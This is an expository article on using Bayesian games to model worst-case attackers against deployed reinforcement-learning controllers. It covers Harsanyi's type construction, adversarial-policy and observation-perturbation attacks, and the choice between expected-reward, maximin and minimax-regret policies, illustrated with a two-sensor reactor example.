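# Bayesian games for modelling a worst-case adversary against a trained decision agent

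## Trained policies, hidden attackers and games with incomplete information

A Bayesian game, or game of incomplete information, is a mathematical model of a situation in which some participants do not know what others want or can do. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in 1967. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) mentions uses in auctions, autonomous driving, intrusion detection in wireless networks and threat modelling in the defence industry.

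Bayesian games also suit a more recent problem, that of protecting a trained controller from interference. An organisation trains the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and deploys it where other people can interfere with it. The organisation is the defender, and whoever interferes is the attacker. The defender rarely knows whether an attacker exists, let alone what it wants or which parts of the system it can reach. A Bayesian game represents this uncertainty as a list of possible attackers, each with a probability, and the defender can look for a policy that does well against the list as a whole.

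### Policies trained on reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a controller might have to hold the temperature in a chemical reactor near a target. At each moment the plant is in some state s (temperature, pressure, valve positions), and the controller takes an action a, such as opening a valve a little. It then receives a reward R(s, a), which is higher the closer the temperature is to the target, and the plant moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes reward now count for more than the same reward later. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) uses the usual shorthand for an MDP, (S, A, R, T, γ).

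A policy π is a rule that assigns, in each state, a probability to every available action. In current systems it is usually a neural network. Training runs the policy many times, often in a simulator, and adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

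where the expectation covers the randomness in both the policy and the plant. Real controllers seldom see the state itself. They see sensor readings, and a policy for such a controller maps the readings so far to action probabilities.

J(π) is an average over the situations that come up in training, so those that almost never come up have almost no weight. The network can behave badly in them with little effect on its score. An attacker tries to make these situations common.

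### The attacker's own learning problem

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets an attacker act on any component of the MDP, including what the controller observes and how the plant moves between states. The defender's reward then depends on the attacker's choices as well as its own, and the MDP becomes a Markov game, in which the two players' actions jointly determine the next state.

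This is easier for the attacker than it sounds. Suppose the defender has finished training and has deployed the policy with its weights frozen. In state s the policy picks each defender action d with a fixed probability π(d | s), and the attacker can treat those probabilities as one more piece of the plant's physics. If the attacker takes action x, the next state is s′ with probability

T′(s′ | s, x) = Σ_d π(d | s) · T(s′ | s, d, x).

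The sum covers all the defender's possible actions, so the defender's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The result is an MDP in which the attacker is the only decision-maker. The reward is averaged in the same way, and standard RL algorithms apply to this MDP.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set out this reduction in *Adversarial Policies*. They defend the assumption of a frozen policy by pointing out that engineers in safety-critical work validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) use the same argument for teams of agents in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, and conclude that a most harmful attacker exists whenever the team's policies are fixed.

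The argument requires a fixed policy. If the controller kept learning during the attack, the probabilities π(d | s) would change while the attacker was still learning them. A policy with memory is less of a problem because the memory's contents can be treated as part of the state, although the attacker may not be able to observe them. The attacker does not need the network's weights. Gleave and colleagues let their attacker play against the policy without limit but gave it no other access. An attacker in that position has to learn by trial and error even if it knows the physics of the plant perfectly.

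Their experiments included a simulated game in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another. An attacker trained for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner won 86 per cent of episodes by collapsing on the ground in contorted positions, while an ordinary opponent won 47 per cent. Further training against this attacker protected the runner from it, but repeating the attack procedure produced a new attacker to which the retrained runner was vulnerable.

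Attacks that tamper with a controller's observations are older, and *RoAd-RL* (2026) traces them to work by Huang and colleagues. These attackers, too, now learn by RL, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) names two such methods, SA-RL and PA-AD. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) treats attacking as an MDP and trains attackers only to evaluate its defence.

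The defender can treat the attacker as part of the environment only if it knows in advance how each possible attacker behaves and that behaviour never changes. The one hidden feature is then which attacker it faces. Eriksson and colleagues note that earlier work treats fixed opponents in this way, as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent does not see the full state. But an attacker that learns will train against whatever policy the defender deploys, so changing the policy also changes the attack. The defender therefore has to reason about an opponent that responds to its policy, without knowing who that opponent is.

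### Harsanyi's construction

The defender's best policy depends on what it believes about the attacker's aims. The attacker's best attack may depend on what it thinks the defender believes, the defender should allow for that, and so on without end. Modelling this regress directly requires probability distributions over probability distributions at every level. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, thought the regress was the basic reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress, and proposed a way around it.

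His proposal replaces the original situation with a game that opens with a lottery. For one defender and one attacker it goes as follows.

1. The modeller lists the attacker's possible types. A type covers everything the attacker knows about itself and the defender does not: whom or what it controls, its goal, its powers, what it sees.
2. Nature, a fictitious player with no interests of its own, draws one type θ from the list with probability p(θ). These probabilities are the prior, and both sides know them.
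3. The attacker sees which type came up. The defender knows only the prior.
4. Both sides play, and the rewards depend on θ as well as on what they do.

The defender still does not know which opponent it faces, but it is no longer unsure of the rules of the game. It knows all of them, including the lottery, and is missing only the lottery's outcome, much as a card player knows the deck but has not seen the other hand. Game theorists already had tools for games with unseen moves, and Harsanyi's lottery let them use those tools for players who are unsure of each other.

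Types can differ in more than their goals. A player may not know what outcome follows from given actions, what the other players want, or which actions they have, and Harsanyi reduces all of this to ignorance about payoffs. He treats an action that a player does not have as equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never take it. A modeller can thus give every attacker the same set of actions, including "corrupt the temperature sensor", and assign a very low payoff to that action for the types that cannot reach the sensor.

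A player's strategy in this game includes a plan for each of its possible types, so an attacker with k possible types has k plans. A real attacker knows its type and has no reason to plan for the others, but the defender needs to consider all k plans because it cannot work out how well a policy will do without knowing what each possible attacker would do against it. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version in which every type is a separate player with its own strategy, and a lottery afterwards selects the type whose choice takes effect. Harsanyi treats the two versions as essentially equivalent. Selten's version is close to practice in machine learning, where each type may get its own attacking network. Eriksson and colleagues likewise assign one policy to each combination of player and type.

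Write σ for the attacker's plan and σ(θ) for the part of it that belongs to type θ. The defender's expected reward is then

U(π, σ) = Σ_θ p(θ) · V(π, σ(θ), θ),

where V is the expected discounted reward that the policy π earns against that one type.

The shared prior in step 2 is the most demanding part of the model. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) call it a strong assumption. In general, it requires every player's beliefs about the others to come from a single distribution that all of them know. The requirement is weaker with one attacker and a defender that has no private information. Any probabilities the defender puts on the attacker's types can then serve as the prior, because there is no second set of beliefs for them to contradict. The model still assumes that the attacker knows these probabilities, but the attacker needs them only to predict the defender's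 policy, so one that can test itself against the deployed policy doesn't need them.

### A controller with two sensors

Suppose the reactor's controller can read the temperature from sensor A or sensor B, and the defender must choose one for a whole run. Sensor A is the better instrument. The model has three attacker types: type A can corrupt sensor A, type B can corrupt sensor B, and type N means there is no attacker. The table gives the defender's prior over these types and its expected reward over a run.

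| | Type N | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward when relying on sensor A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward when relying on sensor B | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Each reward is a value of V after an attacker of that type has done the most harm it can. Corrupting a sensor that the controller does not use has no effect, so 10 appears twice in one row and 8 twice in the other. The controller earns nothing when it uses a corrupted sensor A, but still earns a little when it uses a corrupted sensor B.

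The attacker's plan has three parts. Type N can only stay idle, and types A and B can each corrupt their sensor or hold back, which makes 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 plans without randomisation. Holding back never does the defender more harm than corrupting, so an attacker bent on harm can settle on the plan in which both types corrupt what they can. Against that plan the expected rewards are

relying on A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.0

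relying on B: 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4.

A defender who maximises expected reward under this prior relies on sensor A and earns 0 if the attacker is of type A, though a defender with another criterion might choose differently.

### Equilibrium before and after the types are known

A Bayesian equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other given the prior. The defender cannot raise its expected reward by changing its policy, and no type of attacker can do better by changing its own part of the plan, so neither side would regret its strategy on learning the other's. In the sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi showed that these equilibria correspond exactly to the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its strategy alone. Nash's existence theorem therefore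 applies, so a game with finitely many players, types and actions always has at least one Bayesian equilibrium, although the players may have to randomise.

In the two-sensor example, if the attackers want only to lower the defender's reward, there is an equilibrium in which the defender relies on sensor A and each attacker corrupts what it can. Type B gains nothing by corrupting a sensor the defender doesn't use, but no other action would gain it more. The defender gets 0 against type A in this equilibrium, so equilibrium alone does not guarantee safety.

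Game theorists judge a strategy from three viewpoints, which differ in what the players know.

- Ex ante, no player knows any type, and the payoff is an average over the whole lottery. This is the viewpoint for choosing a policy before deployment, and the 9.0 above is an ex ante figure.
- In the interim, each player knows its own type and not the others'. This is the viewpoint for working out what a particular attacker will do.
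- Ex post, all the types are out. This is the viewpoint for asking how a policy fared against the attacker that actually came, and the 0 against type A is an ex post figure.

Brown University proves that ex ante and interim reasoning lead to the same equilibria. A player's ex ante payoff is a weighted sum with one term for each of its types. The player's plan for one type does not affect the terms for the others, so the player maximizes the sum by maximizing each term. Harsanyi notes an exception for types that occur with probability zero. These types have zero weight in the sum, so an ex ante plan can assign them any action.

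An ex post equilibrium is stricter, because each strategy must remain a best response whatever the types turn out to be. It requires no prior, which is useful for a defender with little confidence in its own probabilities, but it may not exist. In an example from Brown University, one player would have to choose action D against one type of opponent and action C against the other, but cannot see which type it faces. *Robust game theory* defines the robust-optimization equilibrium, which also requires no probabilities, and proves that one always exists in finite games with bounded payoff uncertainty.

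The terminology differs slightly in games that last many steps. Li and colleagues call a policy "ex interim" if it acts on beliefs formed from what the agent has observed so far, and "ex ante" if it uses the prior throughout.

### Zero-sum play, commitment and beliefs

The definitions so far allow for an attacker that doesn't want the defender to fail. It might want to divert some of the plant's output and not care about the temperature. A zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, suits an attacker whose only aim is to cause harm. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* mainly uses this kind of attacker, which minimises the controller's cumulative discounted reward. Zero-sum theory is older than Harsanyi's theory. Gul, in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, recalls that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined two-person zero-sum games in their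 1944 book and showed that a solution exists.

The worst-case value of a policy is the expected reward it earns against the most harmful attack in a stated set. A maximin policy has the highest worst-case value, so it gives the best available guarantee against every attack in the set. Such a policy often has to randomise. For example, suppose a guard can watch one of two doors and earns 1 if the burglar tries the door he is watching, and 0 otherwise. If he always watches the same door, his worst-case value is 0, because a burglar who knows his habit will try the other one. If he chooses by tossing a coin each night, he earns 1/2 on average, whatever the burglar does. Li and colleagues observe that, for the same reason, robust teams may have no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

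A prior and a worst case can appear in a single objective. When each type does as much harm as it can, the defender who maximises expected reward solves

max over π of Σ_θ p(θ) · [ min over σ(θ) of V(π, σ(θ), θ) ].

The average is over the attacker's type θ, and the minimum is over what an attacker of that type does. A policy that is maximin over all types together also takes the minimum over θ, so it does not use the prior.

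In a commitment game, or Stackelberg game, the defender fixes its strategy first and the attacker responds after learning it. This is the natural model for a deployed policy that an attacker can study before striking. The attacker learns the strategy, including its probabilities, but not how the coin will fall on a given night, so the guard with the coin loses nothing by announcing his method. More generally, a defender that can randomise is at no disadvantage from going first in a finite zero-sum game. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* builds on an earlier method by Sun and Zheng that combines a Stackelberg formulation with a maximin rule.

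Over a long run the defender can also learn. It starts from the prior and, after a history h of observations, holds the belief

b(θ | h) = p(θ) · P(h | θ) / Σ_θ′ p(θ′) · P(h | θ′),

where P(h | θ) is the probability of that history if the attacker is of type θ and both sides follow their strategies. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of strategies together with beliefs. Each player must act optimally at every point given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. It does not apply after a history to which the strategies give probability zero, because the formula would then divide by zero, and the definition leaves the belief there open. The concept exists to rule out plans that look optimal in advance only because they call for foolish behaviour in situations the players do not expect to reach. Li and colleagues build their own robust equilibrium on the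 same two conditions.

A policy with frozen weights can still change its behaviour, because the network's input includes the readings so far. If the controller in the reactor example could switch sensors during a run, the same network could rely on sensor A in the morning and stop using it by noon.

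## Describing the attackers as types

A controller can identify which attacker it faces only if that attacker is on the defender's list of types. The list usually starts from a threat model, which states what the defender assumes about an attacker. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides its threat model into the adversary's knowledge, capability and objective. For a type set, it helps to split capability into whom or what the attacker controls and what it can change, including by how much. Each type then specifies both of these, along with what the attacker wants and what it sees before it acts.

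Combining five points of entry, three goals, four budgets and two levels of information gives 120 types, and a defender who gives each type its own attacking network must train 120 networks. The defender can instead merge types, replacing two attackers with one that can do everything either can do and sees everything either sees. The merged attacker can do at least as much harm as either, so a guarantee against it also holds against both. However, the defender then has to prepare for a more capable opponent than the ones it expects.

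### Whom or what it controls

Suppose the defender of the two-sensor plant doubts that an intruder would be limited to a particular sensor, and merges types A and B into a type E that can corrupt either sensor, but only one per run. Type E has their combined probability of 0.2. A defender who relies on sensor A now expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0, down from 9.0, because half the attackers are no longer limited to the sensor it doesn't use. No other policy does better against the merged list.

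The number of attacker types grows quickly as the list becomes more detailed. A plant with 20 sensors has over a million possible sets of corrupted sensors. If the defender assumes that an attacker can reach at most two, 211 sets remain, counting the empty one. A defender interested only in the worst case needs just the 190 pairs, since an attacker that controls two sensors need not corrupt both. Li and colleagues similarly limit the types for teams of agents, where each member is either honest or compromised, by assuming that one member is compromised per episode.

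The defender must also decide whether to model the victims as chosen at random or by the attacker. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compromises agents at random, so that a well-chosen victim does not inflate the measured effect. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes an attacker that chooses the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from their teammates' observations. Random selection gives a fair estimate of the average effect, but a worst-case guarantee has to allow the attacker to choose its victims.

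### What it wants

The simplest attacker goal to model is minimising the defender's reward. This also covers attackers with other motives, because a reward-minimising attacker with the same powers could do anything they do. For example, a thief with those powers who diverts part of the plant's output cannot push the defender's reward below the worst-case value. The defender therefore needs no separate type for the thief if it only wants a lower bound on its reward.

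A policy built to withstand pure sabotage can give up a good deal of reward to prevent damage that no plausible attacker would want to cause. To avoid this, the defender has to write down a payoff function for each attacker goal and work out how each type would pursue its goal. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and it may have several equilibria that give the defender different rewards.

The floor also protects only what the reward measures. If the reactor's reward depends only on temperature, raising the pressure while the temperature stays on target does not lower the reward, so an attacker trained to minimise reward has no reason to look for this attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker that uses a learned model of safety constraints to search for disturbances against robot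 controllers trained to respect those constraints. Adding more reward-minimising types would not help against such an attacker. In the reactor example, the defender has to include the pressure limit in the reward or impose it as a separate constraint.

### What it can change, and by how much

A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), sorts attacks by whether they tamper with the state space, the reward function, the action space or the model itself. Most published attacks target the state space, a category that includes false observations. Tampering with the reward function alters what an agent learns, so it matters little once the weights are frozen. A deployed policy is therefore exposed mainly to false readings, altered actions and altered physics. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes two kinds of attackers that alter the physics.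 Some apply extra forces or shift physical parameters as the system runs, and others set the parameters once per episode. The second kind is easier to model because the attacker makes only one decision per episode.

In most attacks on observations, the controller receives o + δ instead of the reading o, and no coordinate of δ may exceed a budget ε in size. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* applies this limit in raw units, before the controller rescales its inputs, so a value of ε chosen for one plant does not carry over to another. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that such a bound prevents the attacker from replacing an observation outright and allows only disturbances like those that sensor errors produce.

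When two attackers have budgets of different shapes, modelling one does not cover the other. An attacker that can shift every reading by two degrees cannot take over one sensor completely, as type A can, and type A cannot change the other readings. A defender who fears both needs to model two types, or one type with both powers.

One reason to grade types by severity is that training only against the largest budget can fail, even though it covers every smaller budget of the same shape. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that disturbances compound along a run. An attack that is too strong may make the task unsolvable, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak adds little robustness.

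A budget can also apply to a whole run. If the attacker may tamper at most ten times, its best move depends on how many attempts it has left. The state must therefore include a counter with eleven possible values, which multiplies the number of states in the attacker's learning problem by eleven.

### What it sees before it acts

Attackers differ in how much they know about the defender's policy. At one extreme, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes a white-box attacker that has the network's architecture, parameters and training data and can compute exact gradients. The survey calls this assumption idealised but recommends it for testing because it produces the most extreme conditions a policy could face. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* has only recordings of the task performed safely, which need not come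 from the controller under attack.

Andam and colleagues describe an attacker that reads the observations of a team of agents but not their actions, so it cannot train a copy of the team's policy. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then looks for small disturbances that make the predictions fail. Two agents trying to intercept a target may then see it in different places. Across 22 tasks, this attack matched or outdid attacks based on imitating the policy in several cases, and observations from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough to prepare it. A second version reads no observations, and they compare it to GPS spoofing. Poorly informed attackers can evidently do real damage, so a defender should not leave them off its list of types just because they look weak. It may still leave them off if the list includes a white-box type with the same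 budget.

An attacker also may or may not see what the defender is doing when it attacks. In the two-sensor plant, this changes the defender's best policy completely. Suppose the only attacker is type E, which can corrupt either sensor but not both, and that it knows the defender's policy, including any probabilities. The rewards are those in the earlier table.

| | Type E corrupts sensor A | Type E corrupts sensor B |
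|---|---|---|
| Defender relies on sensor A | 0 | 10 |
| Defender relies on sensor B | 8 | 2 |

Suppose first that type E must choose without seeing which sensor the controller uses in this run. Let the defender rely on A with probability p. Its expected reward is

if E corrupts A: 0 × p + 8 × (1 − p) = 8 − 8p

if E corrupts B: 10 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

Type E picks whichever is lower. As p grows, the first expression falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Solving 8 − 8p = 2 + 8p gives p = 6/16 = 0.375, where both equal 5. The defender guarantees itself 5 by relying on the worse sensor most of the time. It cannot guarantee more, because an attacker who corrupts each sensor with probability 1/2 limits it to 5 whichever sensor it uses.

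Now let type E see the choice before it acts, perhaps by watching which sensor the controller polls. Whenever the defender relies on A, type E corrupts A and the reward is 0. Whenever the defender relies on B, type E corrupts B and the reward is 2. The expected reward is

0 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 2p,

which is highest at p = 0. The best guarantee is 2, from always relying on B, and any randomising lowers it. The mixture that guaranteed 5 against the blind attacker earns only 0.625 × 2 = 1.25 here. Keeping the choice of sensor secret is therefore worth 3 units of guaranteed reward. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, prove a general result of this kind for teams with compromised members.

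A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can see the choice could assume that it can, and settle for 2. Or it could split type E into a sighted type with probability w and a blind type with probability 1 − w. For p up to 0.375 the expected reward is then

w(2 − 2p) + (1 − w)(2 + 8p) = 2 + (8 − 10w)p.

Up to p = 0.375, the expected reward rises with p as long as w is below 0.8. Beyond that point it falls whatever w is. The defender should therefore keep the 0.375 mixture unless it thinks a sighted attacker is more than 80 per cent likely. At w = 0.2 the mixture earns 4.25, more than twice what the defender would have accepted if it had used the merged type.

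### One behaviour or a set of behaviours

The types described so far specify what an attacker can do and assume it will do as much damage as it can. Much of the research on types uses a narrower definition. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) define a type as a complete behaviour. They suggest treating it as a black-box program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each action. Experts can write these programs by hand, or software can derive them from past data.

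The two notions lead to different calculations. Let b(θ | h) be the defender's belief after history h, and let Q(h, d, x) be its expected future reward if it now takes action d and the opponent takes x. With one behaviour per type, the value of action d is

Σ_θ b(θ | h) · Σ_x σ_θ(x | h) · Q(h, d, x),

where σ_θ(x | h) is the probability with which the program for type θ picks x. If a type is instead a set X_θ of possible actions with a worst case inside it, the value is

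Σ_θ b(θ | h) · min over x in X_θ of Q(h, d, x).

The first formula takes less computation because the defender is the only decision-maker. A program may learn during play, since it can depend on the whole history. But the defender fixes the program in advance, so the first formula leaves out an attacker that trains against the deployed policy. The second formula includes such an attacker, within the limits of the set.

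*Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) uses the second formula to plan for self-driving cars, where the other road users are varied and unpredictable but not hostile. Types listed by an expert, such as "gives way" and "takes way", don't specify how closely a driver will pass, and recorded traffic contains few examples of rare events such as emergency braking. Bernhard and Knoll instead start with a measurable quantity, such as the gap a driver wants to leave at a crossing, and take its whole physically possible range. They divide the range into K equal parts and make each part a type, so every possible gap belongs to exactly one type.

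The number of types, K, controls how cautious the planner is. With K = 1, the planner prepares for the worst driver in the entire range. As K grows, each type covers a smaller part of the range, approaching a single behaviour, and the planner relies more on its beliefs about which type a driver belongs to.

Computation limits this approach. With 16 types for each of eight other drivers there are 16⁸ combinations, over four billion, so the planner samples them using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Bernhard and Knoll estimate that, for eight drivers and 20 time steps, the number of samples needed grows as the size of the behaviour range to the power 160 with one random behaviour per type, but only to the power 20 with a worst case inside each type. This reduction depends on a shortcut in which each driver picks its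 own most harmful action separately. Bernhard and Knoll argue that the result is close to the worst joint action when encounters are short. That assumption is less safe for an attacker who controls several components and can coordinate them.

In the first experiment, nine simulated agents had to pass through a common point without any two arriving at the same time. The planner controlled one agent, and the others kept changing their target gap within hidden limits. Each planner had 200 trials.

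- With K of 8 or more, the planner with a worst case inside each type reached its goal significantly more often than the one with random behaviour inside each type. It had no collisions, while the other had a few.
- With K = 16 and the hidden limits drawn from a symmetric range, it did as well as a planner that knew the other agents' true behaviour.
- The planner with K = 1 was so cautious that it usually ran out of time.
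- Above K = 16 performance fell again, apparently because beliefs spread over so many types became unstable.

The second experiment was a lane change in dense traffic, again with 200 trials per planner. The simulated drivers varied in five respects, such as desired speed and following distance, while the types varied in only one or two. The worst-case planner had only a marginal advantage over the random-behaviour planner, although it avoided collisions even with only 50 search iterations and the random-behaviour planner did not. Varying the types in two respects (256 types) worked no better than varying them in one (16 types).

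Both experiments drew the simulated drivers from the behaviour model that defined the types, so they show that the method copes with variation inside the model but don't test it outside. Bernhard and Knoll (2021) give some indication of what happens there in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*. They kept 16 types, added a limit β on the share of time the car may break its safe-distance rules, and ran 100 scenarios for each setting. With β at 0.6 or higher the car had collisions, which they attribute to inaccuracies in the predicted behaviour, since a planner given the drivers' true behaviour had none. At lower values the distance rules compensated for the errors in the types. Bernhard's dissertation, *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), continues this work. Li and colleagues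 apply the same structure to deliberate attackers, with a set that contains everything a compromised agent can do.

### Attacks that belong to no type

Suppose the defender adopts the 0.375 mixture because it expects a blind intruder who can corrupt one sensor, but the actual intruder can corrupt both. The controller then earns 0 when it relies on A and 2 when it relies on B, an average of 1.25 instead of the guaranteed 5. The guarantee was calculated correctly, but only for the listed attacker types, which did not include this one.

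The agent may not discover the mistake by observing the attacker during the run. Its beliefs over the listed types always add up to 1, so when none of them fits the evidence well, the best fit among them still ends up with a high probability. Albrecht and colleagues warn that beliefs of this kind are "no measure of truth". In one of their examples, an agent has to choose the same action as another player, who alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's only hypothesis is that the player will go right, left, right, left, so it chooses wrongly at every step while expecting to succeed each time. Wrong types sometimes do less harm. In the same game, an agent with two other hypotheses, each wrong about half the time, completes the task almost at once.

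Longer lists of fixed behaviours do not remove the problem. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) gives its planner 218 hypothetical policies for each opponent and still tests it against "malicious" opponents meant to upset its beliefs. The paper describes testing against every possible opponent as clearly impossible. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) assumes that beliefs about types may be wrong, and studies the trade-off between the opportunity a player misses by distrusting those beliefs and the risk it takes by relying on them.

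A defender can find some of the gaps in its list of types before training anything. The easiest way is to check, for each published attack, whether some type on the list has at least the same powers and information. In a list like that of Li and colleagues, an attacker controls all the actions of one agent. Such a list covers false readings sent to one agent, provided the listed attacker sees as much as the one sending them, because false readings can only lead the agent to take actions that the listed attacker could have chosen directly. The list does not cover the attacks of Andam and colleagues when those attacks disturb every agent's observations at once.

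A modeller can check whether a missing attacker type matters by adding it to a small model. In the two-sensor game, adding an attacker who corrupts both sensors lowers the best guarantee from 5 to 2, so the defender cannot ignore that type. Adding one who can tamper only with sensor B leaves the guarantee at 5, because type E could already do that.

Albrecht and colleagues offer a more formal check that compares two processes. In the first, the agent knows the other players' true types, and in the second it has only its beliefs over the listed types. If the states of the two processes can be grouped so that both move between corresponding groups with the same probabilities, the agent with beliefs is exactly as likely to finish its task within any given time as the agent that knows the types. Standard model-checking software can test for such a match. The check requires the true behaviour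 as an input, so a defender has to supply a suspected attack and can test only the attacks it has thought of.

To look for attacker types missing from the list, the defender can take an existing undefended controller and train an attacker against it with wider powers than any listed type. Training can find attacks that few designers would have listed, such as the collapsing robot of Gleave and colleagues. If the unrestricted attacker does much more damage than the worst listed type, the defender can examine how it did so and add the missing power to the list. If it does not, the list may still be incomplete, because training may have failed to find the worst attack.

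## Choosing a prior and a criterion

After listing the attacker types, the defender must still decide whether to assign them probabilities, what those probabilities should be, and how much average reward to give up for a better worst case. Only then can it choose which policy to deploy. The plant with two sensors is small enough to work these choices out exactly. Its types are again N (no attacker), A (can corrupt sensor A) and B (can corrupt sensor B), with prior probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

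### Three criteria for the two-sensor plant

Let p be the probability that the defender relies on sensor A for a run. Types A and B each corrupt the only sensor they can reach, so it makes no difference whether they see the defender's choice first. The defender's expected reward is 8 − 8p against type A, 2 + 8p against type B and 8 + 2p against type N. The blind type E gives the same expected reward as type A when it corrupts sensor A, and the same as type B when it corrupts sensor B.

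Weighting these by the prior gives an expected reward of 7.4 + 1.6p. A defender who maximises it therefore sets p = 1 and earns 9.0 on average, but 0 against type A.

A maximin defender maximises the lowest of the three rewards. The reward against type N is never below the reward against type A, so only types A and B affect the minimum. The best strategy is the same 0.375 mixture as against the blind type E, which guarantees a reward of 5 and earns 8.0 on average.

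The third criterion is minimax regret. Regret is the best reward the defender could have earned had it known the type, minus the reward it earned. The best rewards are 10 against type N, 8 against type A and 10 against type B, so the regrets are 2 − 2p, 8p and 8 − 8p. The largest regret is minimised when 8p = 8 − 8p, which gives p = 0.5.

| Criterion | p | Expected reward | Worst case | Largest regret |
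|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 9.0 | 0 | 8 |
| Maximin | 0.375 | 8.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Minimax regret | 0.5 | 8.2 | 4 | 4 |

The minimax-regret defender uses sensor A more than the maximin defender does because it has more to lose against type B, where the best choice earns 10, than against type A, where the best choice earns 8. For a defender who averages over a fixed prior, maximising expected reward and minimising expected regret give the same policy. A defender who always knew the type would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.8, so expected regret is 9.8 minus expected reward.

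The case for minimax regret is clearest when some attacker is nearly unbeatable. Adding the intruder who corrupts both sensors lowers the best guarantee from 5 to 2, and a maximin defender must move from p = 0.375 to p = 0 to secure it. This move raises the defender's reward against that intruder by 0.75 but lowers its reward against type B from 5 to 2. The minimax-regret policy stays at p = 0.5 because its regret against that intruder is only 2p, since no policy can earn more than 2 there.

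*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on regret for this reason. It notes that if Nature could choose any prior, it could pick one under which all rewards are zero, making all policies equally good. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) accepts worst-case reward as a criterion if, in every scenario, at least two policies earn different amounts. The scenario in which the intruder corrupts both sensors meets this condition and still determines the maximin policy, so the condition excludes only scenarios in which every policy earns the same reward.

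Minimax regret also has a weakness, which *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls regret stagnation. If the controller could find out early in a run that nobody is attacking, switching to sensor A would reduce its regret against type N from 1 to almost nothing. But the largest regret would still be 4, against types A and B, so the criterion gives no reason to switch. The proposed refinement keeps the minimax-regret behaviour in every situation that the worst cases could have produced, then minimises the largest regret over the remaining cases, and repeats this on smaller and smaller sets.

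### Expected reward with a floor

Below p = 0.375, the expected reward and the worst-case reward both rise with p, so no defender has a reason to choose a p in that range. Above 0.375, each increase of 0.1 in p raises the expected reward by 0.16 but lowers the worst-case reward by 0.8, five times as much.

The defender can choose a point on this line by setting a floor f and solving

max over π of Σ_θ p(θ) · V(π, θ), subject to V(π, θ) ≥ f for every type θ,

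where V(π, θ) is the expected reward after type θ has done its worst. In the plant the only constraint that matters is 8 − 8p ≥ f. The best choice is p = 1 − f/8, and the expected reward is 9 − 0.2f for any floor up to 5. A floor of 3, for example, gives p = 0.625 and an expected reward of 8.4. The minimax-regret policy is what a defender with a floor of 4 would choose.

Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a precedent from 1952, in which the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann bounded the maximal risk and looked for the lowest average risk within that bound. An engineer may find a reward floor easier to defend than a prior, because the floor depends on the plant, which engineers know better than they know its adversaries. The floor could be, for example, the reward below which the reactor is likely to suffer damage.

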